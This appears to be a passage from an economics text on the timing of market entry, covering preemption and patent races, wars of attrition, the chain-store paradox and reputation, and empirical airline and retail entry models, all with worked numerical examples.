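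Fudenberg and Tirole's solution resembles the grab-the-dollar game, in which two players each choose whether to grab a dollar. A player who grabs alone gets it, but if both grab, each loses a dollar. If neither grabs, they play another round. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player grabs with probability one half in every round.

Suppose neither firm has entered by year 8.0. A firm that enters alone gets 25 more than a follower, and if both enter, each gets 25 less than a follower. This is grab-the-dollar with a prize of 25. Fudenberg and Tirole allow any number of rounds to take place in an instant, so the game ends immediately. Each firm leads with probability one third, and both enter with probability one third. Each firm's expected payoff is therefore (41 + 16 − 9)/3 = 16, the same as a follower's.

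More generally, let L be the value of leading, F the value of following (in this formula only) and M the value of entering together. Each firm enters in a given round with probability (L − F)/(L − M). This probability is 50% at year 8.0 and about 19% at year 5, and it approaches zero at year 3.6. The risk that both firms enter in the same round disappears too, so in equilibrium one firm enters at year 3.6, and each is equally likely to be that firm.

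Steg confirms that this is a sensible limit of games in which firms can act only at certain dates. Each such game has exactly one symmetric subgame perfect equilibrium, and its outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's as the gaps between dates shrink. But these games also have asymmetric equilibria in which the firms take turns. If firms can enter once a year, and one expects to act in even years and the other in odd years, the even-year firm enters at year 4 and is worth about 21. If they swapped years, the other firm would lead.

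Mathematicians are still working on how to describe instant reactions in continuous-time games. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, develops a general theory of such games that addresses problems Fudenberg and Tirole left open.

### When firms can agree to wait

Some firms can avoid the race by waiting and acting together. Suppose two firms already share a market, each earning 16 a year, and a new technology would lower unit costs by 3. If only one adopts it, that firm earns 36 and its rival 9. If both adopt, each earns 25. The technology costs 400 today, and the cost falls at 10% a year as before.

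If neither firm ever adopted the technology, each would be worth 160. In a race, the first adoption comes at about year 7.4 and each firm is worth only about 143, so both would be better off without the technology. If they wait and adopt together at about year 21.8, each is worth 165. A firm that adopted first instead could be worth at most 163, by adopting at year 13.9, so waiting together is also an equilibrium. The same is true of any joint adoption date from about year 16.9 to year 21.8.

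Fudenberg and Tirole show that late joint adoption is an equilibrium when the gain from preemption is small enough. Steg adds equilibria in which the firms plan to adopt together but each may adopt earlier at random. In the new market, entering together is worth at most 16 while leading can be worth 41, so the firms would not keep to such a plan. This holds for any profits in the example, as long as a firm earns more alone than with a rival and earns nothing before it enters. Firms that already share a market have existing profits to protect, which gives them a reason to delay adoption.

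### Why an incumbent may outbid an entrant

An incumbent and an entrant would gain different amounts from winning a race. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery used this difference in 1982 to argue that a monopolist will often be the first to patent a rival product.

Suppose an entrant needs a certain patent to enter the market, and the patent would not increase the incumbent's profit. If the incumbent gets the patent, it continues to earn 36 a year. If the entrant gets it, each firm earns 16. The incumbent is therefore willing to pay up to 36 − 16 = 20 a year for the patent, while the entrant will pay at most 16. The incumbent outbids the entrant, even though it may never use the patent.

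The incumbent outbids the entrant whenever monopoly profit is greater than the combined profit of the two competing firms, as it is here (36 against 32). If the firms have the same costs and products, a monopolist can always match their combined profit by producing the same total output, and can usually earn more by producing less. But the condition may not hold if the entrant can use the patent more effectively than the incumbent. For example, the entrant would win the bidding if it would earn 22 under competition while the incumbent earned 16.

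The same comparison determines who wins a patent race. Suppose the cost of developing the patent starts at 400 and falls at 10% a year. The entrant would prefer to wait until year 16.1, but it would develop the patent as early as year 9.2 to preempt the incumbent. By then the cost has fallen to 160, which equals the value at that date of the entrant's future profits. The incumbent would lose profits worth 200 if the entrant succeeded, so it develops the patent just before year 9.2. The patent also keeps the entrant out entirely, so the incumbent never faces the temptation to withdraw that weakens product proliferation.

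Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument assumes firms cannot transfer patents. Suppose the entrant won the patent and could sell it to the incumbent. The sale would raise the firms' joint profit from 32 to 36. If they shared the gain equally, each would earn 18 a year. The patent would then be worth 18 to the entrant and 36 − 18 = 18 to the incumbent, so the incumbent would have no advantage, and an entrant even slightly better at research would win.

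Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that a firm could be sure of finishing first by spending enough. Reinganum showed in 1983 that an incumbent may invest less than an entrant when the date of discovery is random. The incumbent earns its monopoly profit until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry.

Suppose each firm makes the discovery at a rate of 10% a year, leaving research costs aside. The incumbent is worth about 293 while the race continues and would be worth 360 if it won immediately, a gain of 67. The entrant is worth about 53 during the race and would be worth 160 if it won, a gain of 107. The entrant therefore has more reason to speed up its research. The incumbent would have more to gain only if each firm's rate of discovery were above 40% a year. If the new product would make the old one worthless, the incumbent would have less to gain than the entrant at any rate of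 discovery, as long as both firms had the same rate.

Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, replied to comments from Gilbert and Newbery. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about research. An incumbent has the stronger motive when it can see that a rival is about to succeed and can reliably succeed first, and a weaker one when success is distant and uncertain.

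A head start can also decide who wins. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny lead may be enough to make rivals give up if they cannot overtake. A firm that is behind has a reason to keep competing if a single discovery can put it ahead.

A firm that repeatedly wins preemption races need not profit from them. Riordan and Salant (1994) study firms that can adopt one new technology after another. When the firms compete on price, the same firm adopts each time, but the cost of staying ahead reduces the total value of its profits to zero. This need not happen when they compete on quantity.

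### When firms wait for a rival to go first

Firms race because leading is worth more than following. But following can be worth more if the follower learns from the leader's mistakes or copies its product. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) mentions the ulcer drug Zantac as a well-known example of a successful second entrant.

Suppose a firm in the entry example can copy its rival for a quarter of what the leader would pay at the same date. If the first firm enters after year 2.2, the second follows immediately, so the leader never earns the monopoly profit of 36. The best time to lead is now year 16.1, when leading is worth 16 and following is worth 28.

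Each firm therefore hopes the other will enter first, a situation economists call a war of attrition. In the symmetric equilibrium, neither firm enters before year 16.1, and after that each enters at random. By year 20, waiting another year costs a firm about 5 in profit, net of the savings from delay, while its rival's entry would save it about 41. Waiting is just worthwhile if the rival enters at a rate of about 13% a year. The market has an even chance of still being empty at about year 20.8, whereas in the race a firm would have entered at year 3.6.

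In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023), demand fluctuates and the follower's cost advantage can be smaller, so firms may race at some levels of demand and wait at others. When demand is moderate, a follower would hold back for a while, so the leader can expect a period of monopoly. When demand is very high, entry is profitable even if the rival follows immediately. At some levels in between, neither firm enters, because demand is high enough to bring the follower in quickly but too low to make leading attractive. Growth in demand can therefore make entry less likely.

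Uncertainty about the product can have a similar effect. Hoppe considers a technology that is profitable with probability p, where the first adoption reveals whether it works. In the entry example, the leader would then pay the cost whether or not the product succeeds, while the follower would pay only if it does. Leading at the best date is worth 81p² − 40p and following is worth 16p, so firms race only if p is above about 69%. In Hoppe's own model, a small fall in the chance of success can make both firms better off by turning a race into a waiting game.

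Hoppe also reports work with Lehmann-Grube on products that improve with development. Firms always race to be first if quality improves over time at no cost, but they wait if development is expensive enough, because the follower's better product is then worth more than the leader's temporary monopoly.

In a standard war of attrition, waiting is costly and the firm that holds out longest wins. Stańczak and Struski study cases in which waiting is profitable but being last is not. For example, two shops hold old stock after the cost of replacing it has risen. If one raises its price, the other gains customers but may run out of stock and disappoint them. In the symmetric equilibrium, each shop chooses at random when to raise its price. This result assumes that the shops stick to their chosen dates, as in Reinganum's model.

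### Deterrence through timing instead of size

In Dixit's model, the incumbent keeps an entrant out by building a large plant before the entrant decides whether to enter. This deters entry permanently because demand never changes. If demand is growing, a plant that makes entry unprofitable today may only delay entry.

*Entry deterrence by timing rather than overinvestment* (Huberts, Dawid and colleagues, 2015) models an incumbent that can expand once and an entrant that can build once. Demand grows unpredictably, and each firm chooses both when to invest and how much to build. The incumbent usually invests first. Because it acts while demand is still low, it expands by less than it would without the threat of entry, but even a small expansion lowers the price and makes the entrant wait.

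The length of this delay depends on how much of the market the incumbent can supply. If the incumbent expands its capacity from 40% to 50% of the quantity that would drive the price to zero, demand in the model must be 20% higher before the entrant invests. If demand grew steadily at 2% a year, entry would come about nine years later. Huberts and colleagues assume that firms always produce at full capacity, so the model leaves out Dixit's question of whether the incumbent would use its plant after entry.

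The order reverses if the firms cannot choose how much to build, because the incumbent can no longer make a small, early investment. A full-sized expansion would lower the price of the output it already sells. The entrant has no existing sales to protect, so it invests first. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent had the stronger motive because its patent kept the entrant out permanently, whereas expansion here only delays entry.

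Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, is more doubtful that a leader can use capacity to keep a market. In his model, two firms can add capacity at any time, and demand may grow or equipment may wear out. The smaller firm can therefore build just enough to make the larger firm's next preemptive investment unprofitable. Because capacity is irreversible, the smaller firm can commit too. The best equilibrium of this kind for the firms produces the Cournot outcome, in which a leader has no advantage. Novy-Marx accepts that moving early can still be profitable for other reasons, such as when a product becomes more useful as more people buy it.

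## Several entrants and several followers

When a leader faces several followers, the followers respond to each other as well as to the leader. A commitment that would determine the outcome against one rival may therefore leave more than one outcome possible.

### Followers with several equilibria of their own

Suppose the aircraft market has room for Boeing and one other firm. Boeing first decides whether to produce. Airbus and a smaller manufacturer see its choice and then decide simultaneously whether to produce. If Boeing produces, each of the other two earns 20 if it is the only one to join Boeing and loses 5 if both join. Boeing earns 50 alongside the smaller firm but loses 10 alongside Airbus, whose aircraft is a closer substitute for its own.

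Once Boeing is producing, the two followers play the original entry game, which has two pure equilibria. Boeing produces if it expects the smaller firm to join and stays out if it expects Airbus to join. Both resulting equilibria are subgame perfect. Airbus's plan to join is credible because joining is profitable if the smaller firm stays out. No firm is indifferent in either equilibrium, so the multiplicity does not come from ties.

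Several followers can also make leading worse than moving simultaneously. Committing to a mixed strategy never leaves a leader worse off against one follower, but von Stengel and Zamir showed that it can against a team, meaning followers who share the same payoffs. For example, suppose the incumbent that can afford a price war in only one of two towns now faces two entrants, who succeed only if both open in the town it is not defending.

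If all three choose simultaneously, the entrants succeed at most a quarter of the time in any equilibrium. They cannot both settle on the eastern town and expect to succeed, because the incumbent would defend it. Suppose instead that the incumbent commits to defending each town with probability one half, and the entrants know these odds but not which town it will defend. Both can then settle on the eastern town and succeed half the time, because the incumbent can no longer adjust the odds. Any other odds would leave one town defended less than half the time. So if the entrants always coordinate on the town less likely to be defended, the incumbent does worse by leading than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This outcome is not certain, because the entrants may also fail to coordinate after the commitment.

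### Moves that leave every follower one choice

A leader can avoid these problems if one of its moves makes each follower's best choice the same whatever the other followers do. Entry-deterring output does this in the quantity game, because a follower that cannot cover its fixed cost F when it enters alone cannot cover it alongside others either.

Additional followers also make deterrence more attractive. Suppose F is 0.5. The leader can keep everyone out by producing about 10.6, which earns it 15 before its own fixed cost. Against one follower, it does better by producing 6 and allowing entry, which earns it 18. Against two followers that choose simultaneously, it would earn only 12 by producing 6, because both would enter, so it deters them. The fixed cost above which deterrence is better falls from about 0.77 with one follower to 0.30 with two.

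With an unlimited supply of potential entrants, the leader always deters entry. *Endogenous Timing with Free Entry* (Tesoriere 2006) shows this for firms with constant marginal costs. If the leader produced less than the deterring output, firms would enter until the price fell to the entry-deterring level or below. The leader would then sell less without getting a higher price, so it does better to produce the whole deterring output itself. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium with one leader, provided entry is not already blockaded.

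A leader can also remove a bad equilibrium among followers who benefit from each other's actions. *Coordination Failures and Stackelberg Leadership in Housing Development with Network Effects* (Rangan, 2026) studies a neighbourhood where new homes attract shops and transport, which raise the value of other homes. Many small developers each own a site and build if the price of a home will exceed their cost. If they expect little building, they expect low prices and build little.

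Suppose building costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the sites, and a home sells for 15 + s²/80 when s% of the sites have homes. If developers build on the cheapest 20% of sites, the price is 20, which just covers the cost of the most expensive home built and is too low for anyone else to build. If they build on every site, the price is 140, which is more than any home cost to build, so nobody regrets building. Building on 60% is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Slightly less building would push the price below the cost of the most expensive home built, and slightly more would raise the price enough to attract further building.

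Now let a large developer commit first, taking the cheapest sites.

| Sites the large developer builds on | Possible totals after the small developers respond |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 20% or 100% |
| Between 20% and 60% | No further building, or 100% |
| Above 60% | 100% |

A commitment to 40% is not enough, because the price would be 35 if nobody else built and the next site costs 40. Above 60%, the next site is profitable even if no other small developer builds, so expecting the others to stay out no longer keeps a small developer from building.

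Rangan proves that the large developer always goes further than this and builds at least as much as in the high equilibrium. In the example, each home sells for 140 and costs at most 100, so the large developer builds on every site. This earns it more than any smaller commitment would, whichever equilibrium would have followed, so Rangan calls the finding a robustness result and not a theory of equilibrium selection. But the large developer solves the coordination problem by replacing the small developers, so it must be able to acquire and finance all their sites.

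### Rivals that arrive one at a time

Having followers move in turn also avoids a simultaneous game among them. Backward induction may then give a definite answer, though sometimes a strange one. Rasmusen (2017), in *Odd, Enter; Even, Out*, considers a political leader whose position is worth 100. Rivals appear one after another, and each can pay 40 to become a challenger. Everyone in a fight has an equal chance of winning, and the losers disappear. The winner then faces any rivals still waiting.

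- With one rival, the rival enters. A half chance of the prize is worth 50, so it gains 10.
- With two rivals, neither enters. If the first entered and won, the second would challenge it, so the first would have only a quarter chance of keeping the prize and would lose 15 on average. A three-way fight would be worth 33, which is also less than the cost of entry.
- With three rivals, the first enters. After its fight only two rivals remain, and neither will enter.
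- With four rivals, none enters, because a successful first challenger would face three rivals and one of them would challenge it.

As long as the cost of entry is between a third and a half of the prize, one rival enters if the number of rivals is odd, and none enters if it is even. The incumbent is therefore safer with two rivals than with one. It can survive even when each rival would probably beat it.

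Rasmusen was inspired partly by Michael Heseltine's challenge to Margaret Thatcher in 1990. Thatcher resigned, but John Major then entered the contest and won. Rivals may realistically fear a later challenger, but the exact pattern holds only if they know how many others are waiting. Suppose the first rival thinks the number still to come is equally likely to be odd or even, and the later rivals know which it is. Entering then gives the first rival an equal chance of gaining 10 or losing 15, so it stays out. When the prize is larger relative to the cost of entry, the equilibria are more complicated, though some still have no entry.

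### Candidates who choose positions in turn

The answer becomes less definite when entrants also choose where to compete. Dewatripont (1987), in *The Role of Indifference in Sequential Models of Spatial Competition*, studies three firms that choose locations in turn along a line, with customers buying from the nearest. Suppose the first two are a quarter of the way from each end. The third firm gets a quarter of the market anywhere between them, so it has no reason to prefer any particular spot. But its choice can give the first firm anywhere from 25% to 50% of the market. This indifference arises whenever the third firm enters between the other two, and it creates many subgame perfect equilibria.

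Martin Osborne and Amoz Kats studied an election of this kind in the mid-1980s. Voters' views are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each voter supports the nearest candidate. Players decide in turn whether to stand and at what position, and each sees all earlier choices. The candidates with the most votes share a prize of 1, a losing candidate gets −1, and a player who stays out gets 0.

With two players, the first stands at the median, 1/2, and the second joins it there. If the first stood anywhere else, the second could win outright by standing slightly closer to the centre. If a third player moves between them, it stays out, because the last player could beat it wherever it stood. If the middle player also stood at 1/2, the last player could stand just to one side and win almost half the votes, leaving the other two with about a quarter each. If the middle player stood to the left of 1/2,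 the last player could win by standing just to the right of 1/2.

Osborne and Kats conjectured that with any number of players, too, the only subgame perfect outcome is that the first and last stand at the median and everyone else stays out. Osborne's notes, *Arguments related to a conjecture about the subgame perfect equilibria*, include a proof for two players. They also show that, for any number of players, all candidates in equilibrium must receive the same share of the vote, since a loser would have done better to stay out.

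Dagaev (2026), in *Sequential Candidate Entry*, disproved the conjecture with a game of 12 players. In his argument, the first two players take the positions 1/2 and 1/10, which de Vries had proposed in a 2015 master's thesis. The third player can stand at 9/10, the mirror image of the second player's position, and the second and third players then each win a share of at least 1/10 in any equilibrium that follows. Dagaev shows that the later players' equilibrium strategies can be chosen so that any move giving the third player more than 1/10 gives the second player the same amount. The second player therefore gets at least 1/10, which is better than staying out.

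The game therefore has a subgame perfect equilibrium whose outcome differs from the one Osborne and Kats predicted. Dagaev developed the proof with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof does not identify the sequence of moves in the new equilibrium. It is still unknown whether the conjectured outcome is also an equilibrium with 12 players, or whether a counterexample exists with fewer players.

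The construction again depends on ties. Candidates at different positions must receive exactly equal vote shares, and a small change in the distribution of voters could break this equality. Dagaev notes that Osborne proved a related result in 2024 for elections in which only candidates at the same position can tie. In that version, the first and last players do stand as close to the median as the rules allow, and the others stay out.

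### The chain-store paradox

A series of entrants can also face the same incumbent. In 1978 Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns and a potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. In every town, the store and the competitor play the game of fighting or accommodating. If the store accommodates an entrant, both get 1. If it fights, the entrant loses 1 and the store gets 0.

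In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the store never fights, even though it seems natural to fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest. In the 20th and last town, there is nobody left to scare, so the store accommodates whatever it did earlier, and the entrant comes in. A fight in the 19th town therefore cannot affect the 20th, so the store accommodates in the 19th too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

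Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that under this argument the next entrant would be sure that the store would accommodate, even if the store had fought every previous entrant. Selten thought the store would in practice fight early entrants and share the market only near the end, which is why economists call the argument a paradox.

### How a small doubt restores deterrence

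Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose that entrants are slightly uncertain about the incumbent's payoffs. There is a small chance that the incumbent is "tough" and prefers fighting to accommodating. A normal incumbent can then fight to make entrants think it may be tough.

In the game above, the incumbent gets 2 when an entrant stays out, so it gains exactly as much by keeping one entrant out as it loses by fighting one. To avoid this tie, suppose it gets 3 instead. Selten's argument still applies when entrants know the incumbent is normal. But suppose they initially think there is a 1% chance that it is tough.

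In the last market, a normal incumbent accommodates. The entrant stays out only if it thinks there is a more than 50% chance that the incumbent is tough.

With two markets left, a normal incumbent would fight only to keep out the last entrant. Suppose the chance p that the incumbent is tough is below 50%. A normal incumbent can't always fight in equilibrium, because the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would still come in. It can't always accommodate either, because a fight would then convince the last entrant that the incumbent was tough, and a normal incumbent could gain 2 in the last market by giving up 1 now. It therefore fights just often enough that the last entrant's belief that it is tough is exactly 50% after a fight. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight must then be 2p. The current entrant stays out if that chance is above 50%, so its threshold for p is 25%.

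The same reasoning halves the threshold with each additional market.

| Markets left, including the current one | Belief above which the entrant stays out | Chance of a fight if the belief is still 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 2% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 8% |
| 5 | 3.13% | 16% |
| 6 | 1.56% | 32% |
| 7 | 0.78% | 64% |
| 8 | 0.39% | 100% |

With 20 markets, the first 14 entrants stay out. The 15th has six markets left, including its own, and enters because the chance of a fight is only 32%. If the incumbent accommodates, it reveals that it is normal, and every later entrant enters. If it fights, the belief rises to 3.13%, exactly the next entrant's threshold. In equilibrium that entrant stays out half the time, so fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 in the current market and gives it a half chance of gaining 2 in the next. A normal incumbent expects 14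 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 48, compared with 20 in Selten's equilibrium. With more markets, entry would still be likely only in the last six.

Milgrom and Roberts get similar results from a different kind of doubt. In their model, the incumbent never profits directly from a fight, but entrants think it might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always accommodating. As this doubt shrinks, fights become very rare, but the chance that a fight would deter later entrants does not shrink to zero.

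Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's observation that reputation can work even when every entrant knows the incumbent's payoffs are normal, as long as the entrants are unsure whether the others know it. The incumbent may then fight to influence entrants it thinks could still be in doubt. Selten's conclusion requires the incumbent's payoffs to be common knowledge.

The incumbent must also be patient for reputation to deter entry. In this example, a normal incumbent that valued next period's payoff at less than a third of today's would accommodate the first entrant. An entrant that can try repeatedly may also want to build a reputation. Kreps and Wilson show that if each side suspects the other might be tough, they may fight for some time, each hoping that the other will give in.

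The reputation game can have more than one equilibrium. For example, with two markets and a two-thirds chance that the incumbent is tough, there is an equilibrium in which the first entrant comes in and even a tough incumbent accommodates it, because the last entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude such equilibria by requiring that a fight never make entrants think the incumbent is less likely to be tough. Equilibrium play is then unique unless the initial belief exactly equals one of the thresholds, though equilibria can still differ in players' plans for unexpected events.

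The result also depends on the series having an end. Milgrom and Roberts show that with an endless series of entrants, fear of a fight can deter entry even if entrants have no doubt about the incumbent, because there is no last market from which to start backward induction. Many other equilibria also exist.

### When news wears down a reputation

Entrants may learn about an incumbent from other sources, such as its accounts. In Dilmé and Kolb's *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026), everyone sees a noisy signal of the incumbent's type after each market. A normal incumbent can still build a reputation by fighting, but the signals tend to weaken that reputation.

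Entrants still follow thresholds that fall as the number of remaining markets rises. Without news, the thresholds fall towards zero, so even a tiny doubt deters the early entrants in a long enough series. With news, this happens only if the cost of a fight is below a certain limit. Above that limit, the thresholds stop falling, and an entrant with a low enough initial belief enters no matter how many markets remain.

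The limit depends on how long a reputation lasts. Suppose the signal averages 1 for a tough incumbent and 0 for a normal one, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 2. With the payoffs above, Dilmé and Kolb's formulas imply that when the belief is very low, a fight gives a very patient incumbent between about 4.5 and 8.1 markets without entry on average. Each is worth 2 more than a market where it accommodates, so the limit on the cost of a fight is between 9 and 16. A fight that cost 20 would not be worthwhile even for an incumbent that valued the distant future as much as today. If the standard deviation were only 0.4, even the actual cost of 1 would be too high.

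Dilmé and Kolb prove that every equilibrium has the same thresholds. An entrant whose belief is exactly at its threshold could still either enter or stay out, as in Kreps and Wilson's model, where a fight can bring the belief to exactly that point. But Dilmé and Kolb's signals vary continuously, so after the first market the probability that the belief equals a threshold is zero. The outcome, meaning the probability of each possible course of play, is therefore unique unless the initial belief equals the first entrant's threshold. Dilmé and Kolb assume that a tough incumbent always fights, which rules out the equilibrium in which entrants take fighting as a sign of weakness. If the tough incumbent instead decides whether to fight based on its payoffs, the same outcome is still an equilibrium outcome, and it is the only one if the tough incumbent has a strong enough preference for fighting.

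### Several incumbents

In *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, Gilbert and Vives (1986) find that several incumbents do not under-supply deterrence in their model, even though keeping an entrant out benefits all of them and each could leave the effort to the others. The incumbents may even keep an entrant out when they would all earn more by letting it in.

The quantity game with F = 0.5 shows why. A single incumbent would accommodate one entrant. Suppose instead that two incumbents have already paid their fixed costs and choose their outputs simultaneously before the entrant decides. If they accommodate it, each incumbent produces 4 and earns 8, and the entrant produces 2. But either incumbent could keep the entrant out by raising its own output to 6.6, which would earn it 9.3, so accommodation is not an equilibrium. If both incumbents produce 5.3, they deter entry together but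 earn only 7.5 each. Neither wants to cut its output, because that would let the entrant in.

Each incumbent is willing to help deter entry, because the firm that produces more of the deterring output also sells more. But it is unclear how they will divide that output. In this example, either incumbent could produce anything from about 2.3 to 8.2 units, with the other producing the rest of the 10.6 total. Tesoriere finds a similar range of equilibria when several incumbents face unlimited entry. The incumbents always keep new firms out, and in one equilibrium a single incumbent produces the whole deterring output while the others produce nothing.

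Letting the firms choose when to enter does not determine the division either. In Tesoriere's timing game, every firm that produces does so in the first period, because a firm that waited could not produce profitably. The equilibria range from a single dominant firm to the ordinary Cournot outcome with free entry.

Free riding is more likely when deterrence is a pure expense, such as lobbying for stricter licensing, because a firm that pays for it sells no more than one that does not. It can also occur in quantity competition if the incumbents' products differ enough. There may then be one equilibrium with entry and another without, and the incumbents can end up with entry even though they would all prefer the other equilibrium.

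## What data from real markets show

Economists who test these models on real markets usually know which firms serve each market and facts such as its population, but they have to infer profits from the firms' decisions. For example, an airline that serves a route presumably expects to make money there. This inference is harder when the same profits allow several equilibria, because the model then does not determine how often each outcome should occur.

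Suppose two airlines can each serve any of many routes. As in the quantity game, an airline earns 36 on a route if it is alone and 16 if both enter, before paying its fixed cost. Each airline's fixed cost varies by route and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, independently of the other's. Both airlines know both costs, but the economist does not. An airline with a cost below 16 enters whatever its rival does, one with a cost between 16 and 36 enters only if its rival stays out, and one with a higher cost never enters.

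| Equilibrium outcome | Share of routes |
|---|---|
| Neither airline enters | 1% |
| Both enter | 16% |
| Only airline 1 enters | 29% |
| Only airline 2 enters | 29% |
| Either airline could be the only entrant | 25% |

On the routes in the last row, both costs are between 16 and 36. The model therefore predicts only that airline 1 will be alone on between 29% and 54% of routes. An economist who counted the last row towards both airlines would get probabilities that add up to 125%.

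### Counting entrants or assuming an order

One answer is to predict only how many firms enter. In the example, exactly one airline enters on 83% of routes, whichever equilibrium occurs. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss used this approach in the early 1990s. It lets economists apply standard statistical methods, but it also discards information, as Bontemps and Sampaio (2019) point out in *Entry games for the airline industry*. If airline 1 were alone on only 20% of routes, the assumed costs would have to be wrong, but an economist who only counted entrants might not notice. The approach also requires knowing that entry hurts rivals. If the airlines benefited from each other's presence, both might enter in one equilibrium and neither in the other, so the number of entrants would depend on which equilibrium occurred.

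Steven Berry (1992) extended the method to many airlines with different costs, using routes between the 50 largest American cities. According to Bontemps and Sampaio, 2,008 combinations of circumstances allow several equilibria when there are five potential entrants, so calculating each probability directly is impractical. Berry's method instead draws random values for the part of profits that the economist can't see, counts how many airlines could operate profitably, and repeats this hundreds of times. It then searches for the profit function whose simulated numbers of airlines best match the real ones.

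To also predict which airlines enter, Berry assumed an order of entry. In one version, the most profitable airline goes first. In the example, this divides the uncertain 25% of routes equally, so each airline is alone on 41.5%. If airline 1 always went first, it would be alone on 54%. Either assumption gives a precise prediction, but a wrong assumption biases the estimates. Berry found that an airline was much more likely to serve a route if it already had a strong presence at both of its airports, and that profits fell quickly as more airlines entered.

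### Accepting a range of answers

Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, did not assume which equilibrium occurs. They required only that the observed frequency of each outcome lie between the model's lower and upper limits (29% and 54% for airline 1 in the example). Many profit functions may meet this requirement, so the method produces a range for each estimate.

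Ciliberto and Tamer studied 2,742 airport pairs in the second quarter of 2001. The potential entrants were American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of four medium-sized airlines and a group of small low-cost carriers, which makes 64 possible combinations on each route. When they assumed that every airline had the same effect on its rivals, as Berry had, their estimates implied several equilibria in 84% of markets, always with the same number of airlines. When they let the effects differ, their estimates implied several equilibria in 95% of markets. In 52% of markets, even the number of airlines could vary, so counting entrants would not have solved the problem of multiple equilibria there.

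Treating airlines as interchangeable also distorted other estimates. The estimated effect of a route's length on profits was between 4.4 and 7.0 under that assumption, and between 0.1 and 1.0 without it. Neither model predicted individual markets well. The models were right only about a third of the time, even when a prediction was counted as correct if any of the model's equilibria matched the airlines present.

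Ciliberto and Tamer also found that an airline discouraged rivals from a route more strongly if it served many other routes from the same airports. This fits a 1997 theory by Hendricks, Piccione and Tan, in which an airline with a large hub keeps flying a route even at a loss because the route feeds passengers to the rest of its network. Such an airline would be committed to staying, unlike the incumbent that withdraws its coffee to protect its tea. But passengers may prefer an airline that flies to more places, which would also discourage rivals from entering.

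The partial repeal of the Wright Amendment gave Ciliberto and Tamer a chance to test their estimates. Congress passed the law in 1979 to help the newer Dallas/Fort Worth airport by limiting flights from Dallas Love Field to destinations in Texas and a few other states. For 93 markets from Love Field, the model predicted that repeal would reduce the probability that no airline served a market by about 64 percentage points. After the partial repeal in October 2006, Southwest began offering one-stop or connecting flights from Love Field to 43 cities outside the old limits. Service increased, as predicted, but Ciliberto and Tamer acknowledged that the model might exaggerate the size of the effect because it takes each airline's wider network as fixed, while a change this large could lead airlines to redesign their networks.

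Predicted ranges can be wide even when market conditions don't change. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (Kline and Tamer, 2024) divides US airlines into low-cost carriers and all others and estimates an entry game from late 2023 data. It then uses the model to predict outcomes in the same smaller markets under existing conditions.

| Who serves the market | Predicted range | Observed |
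|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6–26% | 16% |
| Only low-cost carriers | 0–21% | 4% |
| Only other airlines | 25–51% | 41% |
| Both | 27–52% | 39% |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about both profits and which equilibrium occurs. If the other airlines could not enter, between 24% and 64% of these markets would have no service, up from the 16% observed. If the low-cost carriers could not enter, the figure would be between 9% and 35%, so the model doesn't show whether the share would rise or fall.

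Economists studying policy still use models that allow for several equilibria. *Carbon Regulation and Competition in the European Airline Industry* (2026) uses such a model of airlines' choices of routes and flight frequencies to estimate a range for the airlines' fixed costs.

### When the order of moves is unknown

Economists using the methods above can mistake the advantage of moving first for a cost advantage. If airline 1 always moves first in the example, it is alone on 54% of routes and airline 2 is alone on 29%. An economist who assumed that the airlines moved simultaneously and that the equilibria were equally likely would conclude that airline 1 had lower costs.

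Blevins (2015), in *Structural Estimation of Sequential Games of Complete Information*, warns that estimates from a simultaneous model mix the effect of move order with that of profitability. He instead estimates a game in which firms move in turn, and applies it to airlines. Backward induction gives a single outcome for each order, and his method works even if the economist does not observe the order.

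In this example, data can separate the two explanations. Moving first helps an airline only on routes with room for one of them, so it does not change the share of routes that neither serves (1%) or the share that both serve (16%). If one airline's costs were spread over a wider or narrower range than the other's, at least one of these shares would change. The economist still has to assume a distribution for the unseen costs, and a wrong assumption could again make one explanation look like the other.

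The model in Yoon's (2020) *Identification and Estimation of Sequential Games of Incomplete Information with Multiple Equilibria* lets firms move simultaneously in some markets and sequentially in others, and each firm has private information about its own profits. Yoon first tested the method on artificial data in which a rival's entry lowered one firm's payoff by 6 and the other's by 4. When the firms moved sequentially but Yoon's estimation treated the moves as simultaneous, the estimated effects were about 1.0 and 1.6, even with 5,000 markets. Using the correct order gave 6.05 and 4.01. Treating simultaneous moves as sequential also produced estimates that were too small.

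Yoon then applied the method to Walmart and Kmart stores in 2,065 American counties in 1997. A 10% rise in Kmart's probability of entering a county lowered Walmart's by 3.3% when Yoon assumed simultaneous moves, and by 6.8% when Yoon estimated the order of moves instead. The data show only which chains were present, so Yoon had to infer the order from the pattern of entry.

| Region | Kmart first | Walmart first | Simultaneous |
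|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | 47% | Below 1% | 53% |
| South | Below 1% | 24% | 75% |
| Elsewhere | 68% | 5% | 27% |

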